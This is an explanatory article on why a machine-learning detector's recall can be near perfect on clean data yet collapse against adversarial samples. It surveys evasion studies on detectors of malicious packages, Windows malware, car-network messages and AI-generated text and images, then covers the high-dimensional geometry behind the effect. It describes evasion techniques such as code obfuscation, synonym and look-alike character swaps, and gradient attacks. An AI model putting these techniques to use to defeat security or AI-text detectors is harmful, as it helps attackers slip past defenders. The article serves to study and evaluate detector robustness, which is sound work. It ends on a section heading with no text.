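# Why a classifier's recall can be near perfect on clean data and collapse on adversarial samples

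## What does recall measure, and what is an adversarial sample?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers in security are detectors with only two classes. For example, a spam filter separates unwanted mail from legitimate mail, and a malware scanner separates malicious files from harmless ones. Developers usually build a detector by machine learning, fitting it to labeled examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They then test it on other examples. Defenders tend to look first at recall, the share of harmful items that the detector flags.

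A detector can have a recall close to 100% on ordinary harmful items and still miss most of the same items once someone alters them to evade it. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial samples or, more often, adversarial examples. The same model at the same setting can produce both results because recall is the share of harmful items in a particular test set that the model catches.

### The counts behind the metrics

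Take an invented detector for malicious files. Its developers test it on 11,000 files whose true class they know, 1,000 of them malicious and 10,000 harmless. The detector flags 990 of the malicious files and 100 of the harmless ones. Statisticians lay such results out in a confusion matrix, with "positive" standing for malicious:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 990 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
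| Harmless | 100 (false positives) | 9,900 (true negatives) | 10,000 |

Four common metrics come straight from the table:

- Recall, also called the true positive rate or detection rate, is 990 / 1,000 = 0.99.
- The false positive rate, the share of harmless files that the detector wrongly flags, is 100 / 10,000 = 1%.
- Precision, the share of flagged files that really are malicious, is 990 / 1,090 = 0.908.
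- Accuracy, the share of all files that the detector gets right, is (990 + 9,900) / 11,000 = 0.99.

Recall uses only the top row of the table and the false positive rate only the bottom row, so neither depends on how common malware is. Precision, however, falls when malware is rare. If the same detector scans a million files, of which 1,000 are malicious, it still catches 990 of them but also flags about 9,990 harmless files, so its precision drops to roughly 9%. Its accuracy stays at 0.99, but a detector that flagged nothing would score 0.999 on the same files.

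A classifier usually computes a score for each file and flags the file if the score reaches a threshold that the developers choose. A lower threshold catches more malware but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. The invented detector, with a false positive rate of 0.01 and a recall of 0.99, is at (0.01, 0.99). The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

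A classifier can reach any recall if its threshold is set low enough, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) trained a naive Bayes spam filter, a simple kind that adds up the evidence from each word separately, and varied the penalty for blocking a legitimate message. With a penalty of 10, the filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages and blocked 2 of 2,412 legitimate ones. With a penalty of 1,000, it blocked only 1 legitimate message but missed 165 spam messages. Raising the penalty lowered recall from 80% to 66%, with no attacker involved.

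### The assumption behind a held-out test

Developers keep the test files out of training because a model can do well on its training data by memorising it. A good result on held-out files then predicts how the detector will do on new files, provided the new files come from the same distribution as the test files. Google's *Peril of Overfitting*, a page of the company's introductory machine learning course, states this condition as the assumption that examples are drawn independently and identically at random from one distribution.

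When future positive samples come from the same distribution as the test samples, measured recall is a good forecast of future recall. If a detector catches 990 of 1,000 positive test samples, a 95% confidence interval puts its true recall between about 98.2% and 99.5%. That interval accounts only for chance in which samples were drawn, not for a change in the distribution they come from.

In security, the population from which samples are drawn changes in response to the detector. Dalvi and colleagues observed that nearly all data-mining algorithms of the time were designed as if the process generating the data were independent of what the analyst did with it, while spammers, fraudsters and intruders rework their material to get past whatever filter is in place. They distinguished this from ordinary drift, in which data change over time for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Adversarial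 change depends on the classifier, so a detector that only keeps up with changes over time does not solve the problem.

### Adversarial samples

An adversarial sample is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, while its true class stays the same. For a detector, the only error that usually matters is classifying a malicious item as harmless. In Dalvi and colleagues' formal model, the attacker can change only positive items and is penalized for each change. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies such attacks as "evasion" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Evasion leaves the detector as its developers tested it, whereas in "poisoning" the attacker tampers with the model or the data during training.

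*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that many papers count an altered input as adversarial only if the classifier got the original right, while others count it either way. The choice changes how 10 files in 1,000 are counted for the invented detector, and could change hundreds for a weak one.

NIST dates the earliest known work on evasion to 1988, but modern research on it begins with spam filters in 2004. That year, Dalvi and colleagues tested a naive Bayes filter that missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When a simulated spammer added up to twenty words to each message, the filter missed all 481. Naive Bayes is a linear method, in which each word raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) showed that more flexible classifiers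 can be evaded too. Its method uses the gradient to change a sample in the direction that lowers the classifier's score fastest, and it evaded support vector machines and small neural networks trained to find malicious PDF files.

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made the subject famous with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network mislabel it. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. A fairly large share of the altered images also fooled other networks, including networks trained on entirely different images, so the errors are hard to explain as a quirk of one training run.

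### What an altered item has to keep

Removing the malicious part of a file makes it harmless, so the detector will be right to pass it. Counting that as an evasion would record a correct verdict as an error. The definition of an adversarial sample therefore needs the condition that the true class stays the same, and how to check this depends on the kind of item.

For photographs, researchers mostly use the size of a change to judge whether it alters the content. If no pixel changes by more than a small amount, the picture still shows what it showed before. Size is a poor guide for spam and malware. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer will not rewrite a message so much that it no longer helps sell the product, but may pad it with anything. Carlini and colleagues likewise allow large changes to malware, provided the program keeps its malicious behaviour.

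Behaviour is harder to verify than pixel values because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) therefore treat two programs as equivalent if they agree on every test in a fixed suite, though the suite may miss differences. They also require that the attacker can make the alteration automatically, and that the result looks plausible to a person who inspects it and survives routine cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs. Several earlier attacks don't meet these requirements. One added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions, but a simple check for unused permissions could remove them. Another may have changed what the programs did, which Pierazzi and colleagues suggest could explain the high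 failure rate among the altered apps.

A classifier usually works on a feature vector, a list of numbers computed from the file. Pierazzi and colleagues write this computation as φ(z) = x, where z is the object and x is its features. An attack in "feature space" edits x directly, looking for a change δ that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ. An attack in "problem space" edits the real object z, which in turn changes x.

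The distinction hardly matters for images, where the pixels are the input, but it matters a great deal for software. Suppose the invented detector used two features, the size of a file and the number of scripts inside it. One can set the size to zero and leave the number of scripts at three, but no such file exists. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of attacks on detectors that judge a program by the sequence of system functions it calls, notes that the mapping from programs to features is generally not surjective, meaning that some points in feature space correspond to no executable program. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) adds that the mapping is usually neither invertible nor differentiable. An attacker therefore can't simply convert chosen features back into a program, and gradient methods that work well on images do not carry over directly. Editing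 the real program also tends to change features that the attacker did not want to change.

A well-chosen constraint can sometimes make simulated attacks much more realistic. Biggio and colleagues attacked PDF detectors that used counts of keywords in the file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF risks corrupting it, while adding one is easy, so they allowed the simulated attacker only to raise the counts.

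A recall figure from a pure feature-space attack is therefore too low if the attack relied on feature vectors that no working file can have. It may also be too high, because such attacks normally cap the total change in the features, while a real edit to a program can change many features at once without affecting its behaviour. Pierazzi and colleagues consider the cap less relevant once the attacker works on real objects.

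### Threat models and adversarial recall

Any detector fails against an attacker who can do anything, so a claim about robustness needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim that a defence works is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

An attacker could aim for a score just below the classifier's threshold or for the lowest score possible. Biggio and colleagues assume the attacker wants the lowest score, since a defender could catch a sample just below the threshold by lowering the threshold slightly.

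In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the trained model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about its inner workings but can often submit inputs and see the resulting verdicts or scores. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box. White-box access to a commercial scanner is often unrealistic, but evaluators use it to test a system against the worst case. Hiding the model may also protect it less than expected. Biggio and colleagues simulated an attacker who couldn't see the trained model and had to build a substitute from 100 sample files labelled by the target detector. The basic form of their attack succeeded only slightly less often than it did with full knowledge.

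The attack budget is the limit on what the attacker may change or use. It was twenty added words in the spam experiment and up to fifty added keywords for the PDF files. For images, it is commonly a cap on how much any single pixel may change, and for black-box attacks it can be a limit on the number of queries.

Once the threat model is fixed, a detector f can be tested against a particular attack A, which turns a malicious item x into an altered item A(x). Clean recall is the share of malicious items for which f flags x. Adversarial recall is the share for which f flags A(x), with the same items and the same threshold. Biggio and colleagues in effect plotted adversarial recall by showing the share of malicious PDFs missed, at a false positive rate of 0.5%, as the attack's budget rose from zero to fifty keywords. An attack with a budget of zero changes nothing, so the starting point of the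 curve gives clean recall. Adversarial recall is always specific to an attack, and a better attack within the same budget could push it lower, towards what researchers call worst-case recall.

In the invented example, an attacker now alters the 1,000 malicious files within a stated budget, and every one still runs and does the same damage. The 10,000 harmless files, the model and the threshold stay the same, so the false positive rate is still 1%. The detector caught 990 of the original malicious files but catches 240 of the altered ones.

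## How far does recall fall when inputs are altered to evade detection?

The invented detector's fall from 99% to 24% is close to one that researchers have measured. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) built a detector for malicious packages on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.27% of ordinary malicious packages and 24.30% of the same packages after an automated attack had rewritten them. Other studies report anything from no fall to a recall of zero, depending on the model, the attack and how much the attacker may change.

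### Malicious Python packages

Montaruli and colleagues used MalwareBench, a 2023 collection of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 harmless packages. Their detector turns each package into nearly 400 numbers, such as how often the code calls each of 215 security-sensitive functions, how random its text strings look and how many web addresses it contains. Some of the numbers count signs of obfuscation, which means disguising code to make it hard to analyse.

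They trained three kinds of model on these numbers. A decision tree sorts packages by a series of yes-or-no tests. A random forest combines the votes of many such trees, and XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. For each kind, they split the data into five parts and trained five detectors, tested each on the part left out of its training, and averaged the results. For comparison, they ran GuardDog, an open-source scanner that uses fixed rules instead of machine learning.

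The black-box attack changes a package's source code but not what the code does. It can disguise strings, rename functions, add code that has no effect, or write the same call in a different form. An optimisation program applies such changes over several rounds, using the detector's score to find the ones that lower that score most. The researchers ran the attack separately against each model and used unit tests and some real malicious packages to check that the code still worked. They did not alter the harmless packages, so the threshold for a 1% false positive rate stayed the same.

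Altering the packages cut the random forest's recall from 90.54% to 12.10% and the decision tree's from 69.14% to 4.60%. GuardDog's recall, already only 6.63%, fell to 1.00%. XGBoost had the highest recall on altered packages, but the share of malicious packages it missed still rose from about 1 in 21 to 3 in 4. The random forest's recall was less than five points below XGBoost's on ordinary packages, but only half of XGBoost's on altered ones.

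The choice of features also affected recall more on altered packages than on unaltered ones. Montaruli and colleagues had extended an earlier tool's feature set, partly by adding counts of obfuscation signs. With the earlier set, XGBoost caught 93.00% of unaltered malicious packages and 14.00% of altered ones. The new features raised recall by about two points on unaltered packages and ten points on altered ones.

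Adversarial training recovered most of the loss. The researchers attacked the malicious packages in the training data, added a fifth of the altered packages to the training set and retrained XGBoost. They then ran the attack from scratch against the new model, which caught 95.64% of ordinary packages and 86.81% of altered ones. The second attack drew on the same kinds of change as the first, so recall may be lower against an attacker who uses other kinds. In *GradEscape* (2025), a study of detectors for AI-written text, adversarial training cut the success rate of one attack program to 11%, but a different version of the program brought it back up to 71%.

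### Recall on real uploads

Montaruli and colleagues also ran XGBoost on the 122,398 releases that appeared on PyPI over 80 days in late 2024, of which 354 were malicious. At a 1% false positive rate, the ordinary model caught 242 of the malicious releases (68.36%) and the adversarially trained one caught 246 (69.49%). Both figures are more than 26 points below the benchmark result, although nobody had targeted this detector.

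The obfuscation used in the laboratory attack can't explain much of that gap, because the adversarially trained model caught only four more packages than the ordinary model. Together, the two models caught 254 malicious packages, and 66 of these (26%) showed the kinds of obfuscation used in the attack. The adversarially trained model caught 65 of the 66 and the ordinary model caught 59. Among packages without obfuscation, the ordinary model caught two more. Most of the gap probably comes from ordinary differences between the 2023 collection and the 2024 uploads.

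The 26% leaves out the packages that both models missed, and obfuscation may be more common among those. The recall figures may be too high because the researchers identified malicious releases from two public databases and their own review of what the detectors flagged, so a malicious package missed by all of these counts as harmless.

The small gain from adversarial training is also less certain than it looks. The researchers added between 10% and 100% of the adversarial packages to the training set and chose the best share using the same 2024 uploads. Only the 20% share beat the ordinary model. Adding all of the adversarial packages reduced recall to 41.24%.

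A second collection, from 37 days in 2025, is a fairer test. Adversarial training raised recall on its 216 malicious releases from 68.06% to 70.83%. When the researchers added the 2024 uploads to the training data, recall was 77.31% without adversarial training and 83.33% with it, so the newer data helped more than adversarial training did. The choice of threshold mattered even more. The final detector caught 90.74% of the malicious releases at a 10% false positive rate but 42.59% at the 0.1% rate that the researchers considered practical for PyPI's maintainers.

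### Windows programs and vehicle networks

Recall on Windows malware also falls in two stages, first on new files and then on altered ones. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran five programs that alter malware automatically, in six set-ups, on two collections of real malicious files. For each file, they generally kept the variant that scored lowest on EMBER, a research classifier widely used as a benchmark. EMBER's developers reported that their original model caught more than 92.99% of malware at a false positive rate below 0.1%. The 2018 version caught 42.1% and 73.4% of the files in the two new collections before any alteration. Košťál and Jureček used a threshold meant to keep false positives below 0.1%, but did not check that it does so for this version.

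Of the files that EMBER had caught, 98.35% in the first collection and 92.20% in the second evaded it after alteration. These attack success rates exclude the many files that EMBER missed from the start. An attacker would have no reason to alter those, so they remain misses, and recall over all the files falls from 42.1% to 0.7% in the first collection and from 73.4% to 5.7% in the second. Košťál and Jureček did not test whether the altered files still run, and they note that the tools sometimes produce faulty files, so some of the evasions may not be genuine.

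They also used EMBER's features to train a new classifier on each collection, then tested it on altered files that weren't designed to evade it specifically. The first classifier's recall fell from 99.2% on clean files to 73.9% on altered ones, and the second's fell from 97.5% to 27.1%. The smaller drop is probably due more to the first collection's data than to the classifier. That collection covers only 17 malware families and contains many similar files. The classifier trained on it caught only 27.5% of the unaltered malware in the other collection.

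*Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs* (Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta, 2026) describes an attack on a detector of a different design. The detector is a transformer, the kind of model behind language models. It classifies a program from a sequence of 16 function calls taken from the program's control-flow graph, which maps which parts of the program can run after which others. When trained on about 9,600 files, it had an accuracy of 95.35% and a false positive rate of 3.57%; when trained on about 148,000, it had an accuracy of 94.69% and a false positive rate of 3.63%. The paper does not give recall, but these figures imply about 95% and 94% respectively if the test files had the same mix of classes as the whole collection.

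The attacker in this study had full access to the model. The attack used an explanation method to identify the function names that pushed the verdict towards "malicious", then replaced those names with invented ones. It succeeded on 88% to 91% of the malicious samples against the model with less training data, and on 62% to 70% against the model with more. Wheeler and colleagues changed only the sequence of calls and did not rebuild any working programs, though they argue that one could do so by moving functions into a separate library file. An attacker who had to keep the malware running might succeed less often.

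The controllers in a car exchange short messages over a shared network, the Controller Area Network (CAN), which cannot check who sent them. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, trained five models to recognise malicious messages from their eight data bytes, using recordings from a real car. In one scenario, forged messages control the reverse light. A decision tree missed 273 of the 15,195 malicious messages, a recall of 98.2%. The researchers then altered these messages, changing each byte, which can be anything from 0 to 255, by at most 5. The tree missed 14,433 of them, and its recall fell to 5.0%.

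Recall on clean data may be overstated because it was calculated over all the malicious messages in the scenario, apparently including some from the training data. Hossain and Moriano do not claim that an altered message still has the original's effect on the car, so some of the altered messages may not be true adversarial samples.

The study's attack success rates count every altered message that a model misses, even if the model had also missed the original. In a scenario with false engine temperatures, the success rate against a neural network was 100%, but the network had missed all 88 malicious messages before anyone altered them. The study's best clean scores came from a scenario with forged correlated signals, where several models reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 1.000, but the study has no evasion results for that scenario.

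### AI-written text and AI-generated images

Detectors of AI-written text have much lower recall even on unaltered text when few false positives are allowed. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine of them on texts from 11 language models and from human writers. Each detector's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of unaltered human texts. The best detector, Binoculars, caught 74% of the AI-written texts, and the worst caught 21%. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between language models. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones perfectly but did worse than chance on texts from MPT, an older model.

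Shill and Nandi applied eleven automatic alterations, none of them tailored to a particular detector. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut Binoculars' recall from 74% to 30%. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and a synonym is usually less predictable than the word it replaces, which makes the text look more human. Paraphrasing cut recall only to 68%, and misspellings to 72%. Two detectors that learn from labelled examples started with much lower recall and lost fewer percentage points, falling from 24% to 16% and from 23% to 17%.

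Swapping letters for look-alikes from other alphabets cut the recall of both those detectors to zero and that of Binoculars to 16%. A simple cleaning step that turns the look-alikes back into ordinary letters restored each detector to between 86% and 104% of its clean recall, though no such step can undo the synonym substitutions. Reported results for the same detector and the same look-alike attack could therefore differ greatly depending on whether the developer cleans the input.

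An alteration can also raise recall. Inserting invisible characters raised Binoculars' recall from 74% to 80%, but the detector also flagged 62% of human texts containing the same characters, because it was responding more to the alteration than to who wrote the text.

Attacks built to defeat detectors reduce recall more than these fixed alterations do. Shill and Nandi report that *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a paraphrasing model that lowered mean recall to 0.1% at a 1% false positive rate.

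Studies of image detectors seldom report recall at a fixed false positive rate, but both figures can be worked out from *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), which gives accuracy separately for five sets of face images. Accuracy on the two sets that contain only generated faces is recall, and the error rate on the three that contain only real photographs is the false positive rate. ResNet, a standard image network, detected 99.99% and 99.98% of the generated faces in the two sets and wrongly flagged at most 0.03% of the real ones. Its recall fell to zero under a white-box attack that made changes too small to see.

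With adversarial training, the network caught 99.98% of the attacked images in one of the generated sets and 70.77% in the other, where its clean recall dropped from 99.98% to 82.53%. Clean recall could fall much further on images from a source outside the training data. A network trained on a single generated set caught every unaltered image in the other set before adversarial training, but only 1.50% of them afterward.

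Sun and colleagues also tested DIRE, a detector that classifies the difference between an image and a diffusion model's reconstruction of it. Without adversarial training, its recall under attack was 99.73% on one generated set and 38.94% on the other. In their published training procedure, the attack ignores the reconstruction step. If the test attack also ignored it, an attacker who took it into account might lower recall further.

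In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked the reconstruction in three related detectors, which treat an image as generated if its reconstruction is very accurate. The area under the ROC curve fell substantially for all three as the researchers raised the permitted change per pixel from 1 to 10, on a scale of 0 to 255. The researchers report no recall because such detectors come without a threshold, and the scores vary too much between datasets to set a reliable one.

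Attacks also reduce the accuracy of other image detectors. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) reports that changing each pixel by at most 1 on the same scale reduced accuracy to below 1%. With a defence called TRIM, accuracy under the same attack was between 58% and 95%.

An attacker can make a detector perform worse without having access to it. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) optimised altered images against seven detectors at once, then tested them on other detectors, all of which did worse on the altered images. They offer the images as a quick test and state that a detector that fails it is not robust, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack made for it.

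### The results side by side

The table gives recall before and after attack for the studies that report it or provide enough data to calculate it. The false positive rates are for unaltered harmless items. The studies differ in data, attack and threshold, so the table is most useful for comparing results within one study.

| Study | Detector | What the attacker knows and may change | False positive rate | Clean recall | Recall under attack |
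|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montaruli and colleagues | XGBoost | Sees scores; rewrites code, keeping its behaviour | 1% | 95.27% | 24.30% |
| Montaruli and colleagues | Random forest | Same | 1% | 90.54% | 12.10% |
| Montaruli and colleagues | Decision tree | Same | 1% | 69.14% | 4.60% |
| Montaruli and colleagues | XGBoost, adversarially trained | Same, with a new attack on the retrained model | 1% | 95.64% | 86.81% |
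| Košťál and Jureček | EMBER, first collection | Best of six set-ups, some aimed at EMBER; edits files | Meant to be below 0.1% | 42.1% | 0.7% |
| Košťál and Jureček | EMBER, second collection | Same | Meant to be below 0.1% | 73.4% | 5.7% |
| Košťál and Jureček | New classifier, first collection | Files made against other detectors | Not stated | 99.2% | 73.9% |
| Košťál and Jureček | New classifier, second collection | Same | Not stated | 97.5% | 27.1% |
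| Wheeler and colleagues | Transformer, less training data | Full access; replaces function names in the features | 3.57% | About 95% | 9–12% |
| Wheeler and colleagues | Transformer, more training data | Same | 3.63% | About 94% | 30–38% |
| Hossain and Moriano | Decision tree, reverse-light scenario | Full access to a neural network, not to the tree; changes each byte by up to 5 | 0.36% | 98.2% | 5.0% |
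| Hossain and Moriano | Extra trees, same scenario | Same | 0.36% | 98.2% | 49.7% |
| Shill and Nandi | Binoculars | No knowledge; replaces a fifth of the words | 1% | 74% | 30% |
| Shill and Nandi | Binoculars | No knowledge; paraphrases the text | 1% | 74% | 68% |
| Shill and Nandi | RADAR, a trained classifier | No knowledge; replaces a fifth of the words | 1% | 24% | 16% |
| Sun and colleagues | ResNet, first generated set | Full access; makes invisible changes to pixels | At most 0.03% | 99.99% | 0.00% |
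| Sun and colleagues | ResNet, adversarially trained, same set | Same | At most 0.28% | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| Sun and colleagues | DIRE, second generated set | Same, perhaps ignoring the reconstruction | At most 0.11% | 99.89% | 38.94% |

### Why some falls are small

The vehicle study allows the cleanest comparison, because Hossain and Moriano varied the attack, the permitted change and the model on the same messages. Of their three gradient methods, the first takes one step in the direction that most increases the model's error, the second takes several smaller steps, and the third does the same but starts from a random point near the original. In the reverse-light scenario, the first two had no effect on the decision tree, which missed the same 273 messages as before. The third, with the same limit of 5 per byte, caused the 14,433 misses. Changes that would fool the tree therefore existed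 within that limit, but the first two methods did not find them.

When the third method could change each byte by at most 1 instead of 5, the decision tree's recall was 41% instead of 5%. The choice of model affected recall about as much. Extra trees, a variant of the random forest that builds each tree with more randomness, had the same clean recall as the decision tree, but its recall was still 85% at the smaller limit and about half at the larger one. In another scenario, where the malicious messages carry random data, extra trees missed none under any of the attacks, while XGBoost missed about half under the strongest.

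Recall also depends on whether the attacker targeted the detector being tested. Košťál and Jureček cite results for AMG, one of the programs they used to alter malware. After being trained against EMBER, AMG evaded EMBER 53.84% of the time, another research classifier 11.41% of the time, and commercial antivirus products 2.31% of the time on average. In their own tests, most of the leading antivirus products also resisted the altered files well.

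Whether the programs targeted a classifier doesn't fully explain how often they evaded it. EMBER2024, a successor to EMBER with newer training data and more features, caught 97.6% of the unaltered files in the first collection, and the programs had little success against it even when Košťál and Jureček targeted it directly. Commercial products aren't always safe either. MalwareTotal's developers report that their program, another of the five, evaded two commercial products at rates of 92.63% and 98.52%.

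## How can errors be too rare to show in a test yet lie close to most inputs?

The decision tree in the vehicle study missed only 1.8% of the malicious messages as recorded, but changing each byte by at most 5 units could make it miss 95% of them. The first figure is an error rate, the share of inputs that a model gets wrong. The second depends on how far a typical input is from the nearest one that the model gets wrong. An ordinary test estimates only the error rate, which can be low even when this distance is small.

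*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses E for the set of all inputs that the model gets wrong. μ(E) is the probability that a random input from the data falls in E, and d(E) is the average distance from a random input to the nearest point in E. If the data are the malicious inputs to a detector, μ(E) is the share that the detector misses, so clean recall is 1 − μ(E) and does not depend on d(E).

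If a model's input is a single number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the model gets 1% of values wrong, the average distance to an error depends on where the errors lie. It is about 0.49 if they all lie between 0.99 and 1, and about 0.0025 if they form 100 tiny intervals spread evenly over the range. The average distance can therefore differ nearly 200-fold at the same error rate. When each input consists of hundreds of numbers, errors can be close to almost every input even if they are arranged to be as far away as possible.

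### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues showed this on an artificial task in which the right answer is known for every input. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, which represents a point in 500-dimensional space. Every point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere it is on.

A neural network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, correctly classified all 20 million new test points, 10 million from each sphere. By a standard rule of thumb, that result puts the true error rate below about 1.5 in 10 million with 95% confidence, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

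The researchers then searched for errors with a gradient attack that moved a random point in small steps. After each step, they rescaled the point back onto its own sphere, so its true class never changed. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error the search found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart, about seven times as far.

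Plots of the network's decision boundary show why a random test finds no errors. The boundary ran almost exactly midway between the spheres on a flat slice along two random directions, but it was badly warped on a slice that included a direction found by the attack.

The results depended heavily on the number of dimensions. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors, though some may exist. With 100 dimensions, the nearest errors were about 0.7 away.

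### The theorem

For this task, Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on how far away any model's errors can be. If a model correctly classifies a share p of the inner sphere, where p is at least one half, then d(E) is at most a constant times Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

For large n, the greatest possible average distance to an error is approximately Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and μ, short for μ(E), is the fraction of points the model gets wrong. This approximation closely matched a simulation with a million random points. If a model gets 1% of points wrong, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the greatest possible average distance is 2.33/7.07, or 0.33, in 50 dimensions and 2.33/22.4, or 0.10, in 500. The table gives results for other cases. All distances are on a sphere of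 radius 1, where two random points are typically about 1.41 apart.

| Share of points misclassified | n = 50 | n = 500 | n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 1 in a million | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Lowering the error rate increases the distance from inputs to the nearest error, but only slowly. To double that distance from 0.10 to 0.21 in 500 dimensions, a developer would have to cut the error rate about 6,000-fold, from 1% to under 2 in a million.

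Errors can be rare yet close to most inputs because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, whichever direction is called north. On a sphere of radius 1, a point's height above the equator is one of its n coordinates, and the squares of all n coordinates add up to 1. The average square is therefore 1/n, so a typical height is about 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Because so little of the surface is higher up, a cap around the north pole that holds 1% of it extends down to a height of 0.10. Points near the equator are then only about 0.10 away from the cap.

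A cap is also the best case for the defender. An older result in geometry shows that no other error region of the same size is farther from the rest of the sphere on average. Mathematicians call the general phenomenon concentration of measure. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a space as concentrated if any set with, say, 1% of the probability is a small distance from almost all of the points, such as 99% of them.

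Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, in three designs that ranged from a very simple network to one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum the theorem allows. On this task, therefore, the only way to move the errors much farther away is to make fewer of them. Most errors also have correctly classified points nearby, so adversarial samples are nothing special here, and a defender could not hope to recognise them by a shared feature.

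### Why random changes rarely find the errors

Adding random noise to test inputs is a poor way to find nearby errors in high dimensions, because a random step is almost at right angles to any particular direction. Suppose a flat boundary lies 0.1 away from a point in 500 dimensions. A step of length 0.1 straight towards the boundary reaches it. A random step of the same length typically moves the point only 0.1/√500, or 0.0045, towards the boundary or away from it. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) proves more generally that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to adversarial changes by a factor proportional to the square root of the dimension.

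*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) analyses a high-dimensional setting in which a tester would need to try an exponentially large number of random changes to expect a single error, even around a highly susceptible input. Defences that probe an input with random changes could need just as many.

Larger noise crosses the boundary more often. In the example above, noise ten times as long as the direct step crosses it about 1.3% of the time. This may be why *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports many errors around most test images when random noise is added, even for models trained with noise. A noise test can therefore give some warning of nearby errors, but the noise must be much larger than the change an attacker needs.

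A directed search can also fail, as two of the three gradient methods did against the decision tree in the vehicle study. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, builds a formal theory around the distinction between the share of the data within a given distance of an error and a particular attack's ability to reach those errors with the information it has.

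### Wrong coefficients that add up to right answers

The simplest of the three designs shows how a model can be almost perfectly accurate without having learned the task. Its single hidden layer squares its inputs, and Gilmer and colleagues showed that its output reduces to

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where the z's are the coordinates of the point after a rotation and the α's are coefficients set by training. A negative result means the inner sphere and a positive one the outer. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the sum before subtracting 1 is a weighted average of the coefficients. On the outer sphere it is 1.69 times such an average. The network is right about every point only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.69, or about 0.59, and 1.

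For a random point, however, only the average of the coefficients matters. Suppose half of the coefficients are 0.4 and the other half 1.2, so that all 500 are outside the permitted range. A random point's squared length is spread almost evenly over the coordinates, so its sum is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and about 1.35 on the outer, and the classifier labels both correctly. It misclassifies an inner point only if more than three quarters of the point's squared length falls on the coordinates with the larger coefficient. Fewer than one random inner point in 10¹⁶ meets that condition, but an attacker can make a typical one meet it by moving it a distance of only 0.26.

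Gilmer and colleagues also trained the network on a million points. It made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper's text gives 325 of the 500 coefficients as out of range and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, while the figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. Either rate is far too low for any test to detect.

Ordinary training does not correct this, because it minimises the average loss. When the researchers started the network with every coefficient in the permitted range and continued training, the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial samples again. A related calculation shows that a classifier of this type in 2,000 dimensions could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴.

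The errors were avoidable even in high dimension. When trained on the larger supply of 50 million points, the same network ended with all 500 coefficients in range and made no errors anywhere on either sphere. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the distance to errors only for models that make some.

### How far real data resemble the spheres

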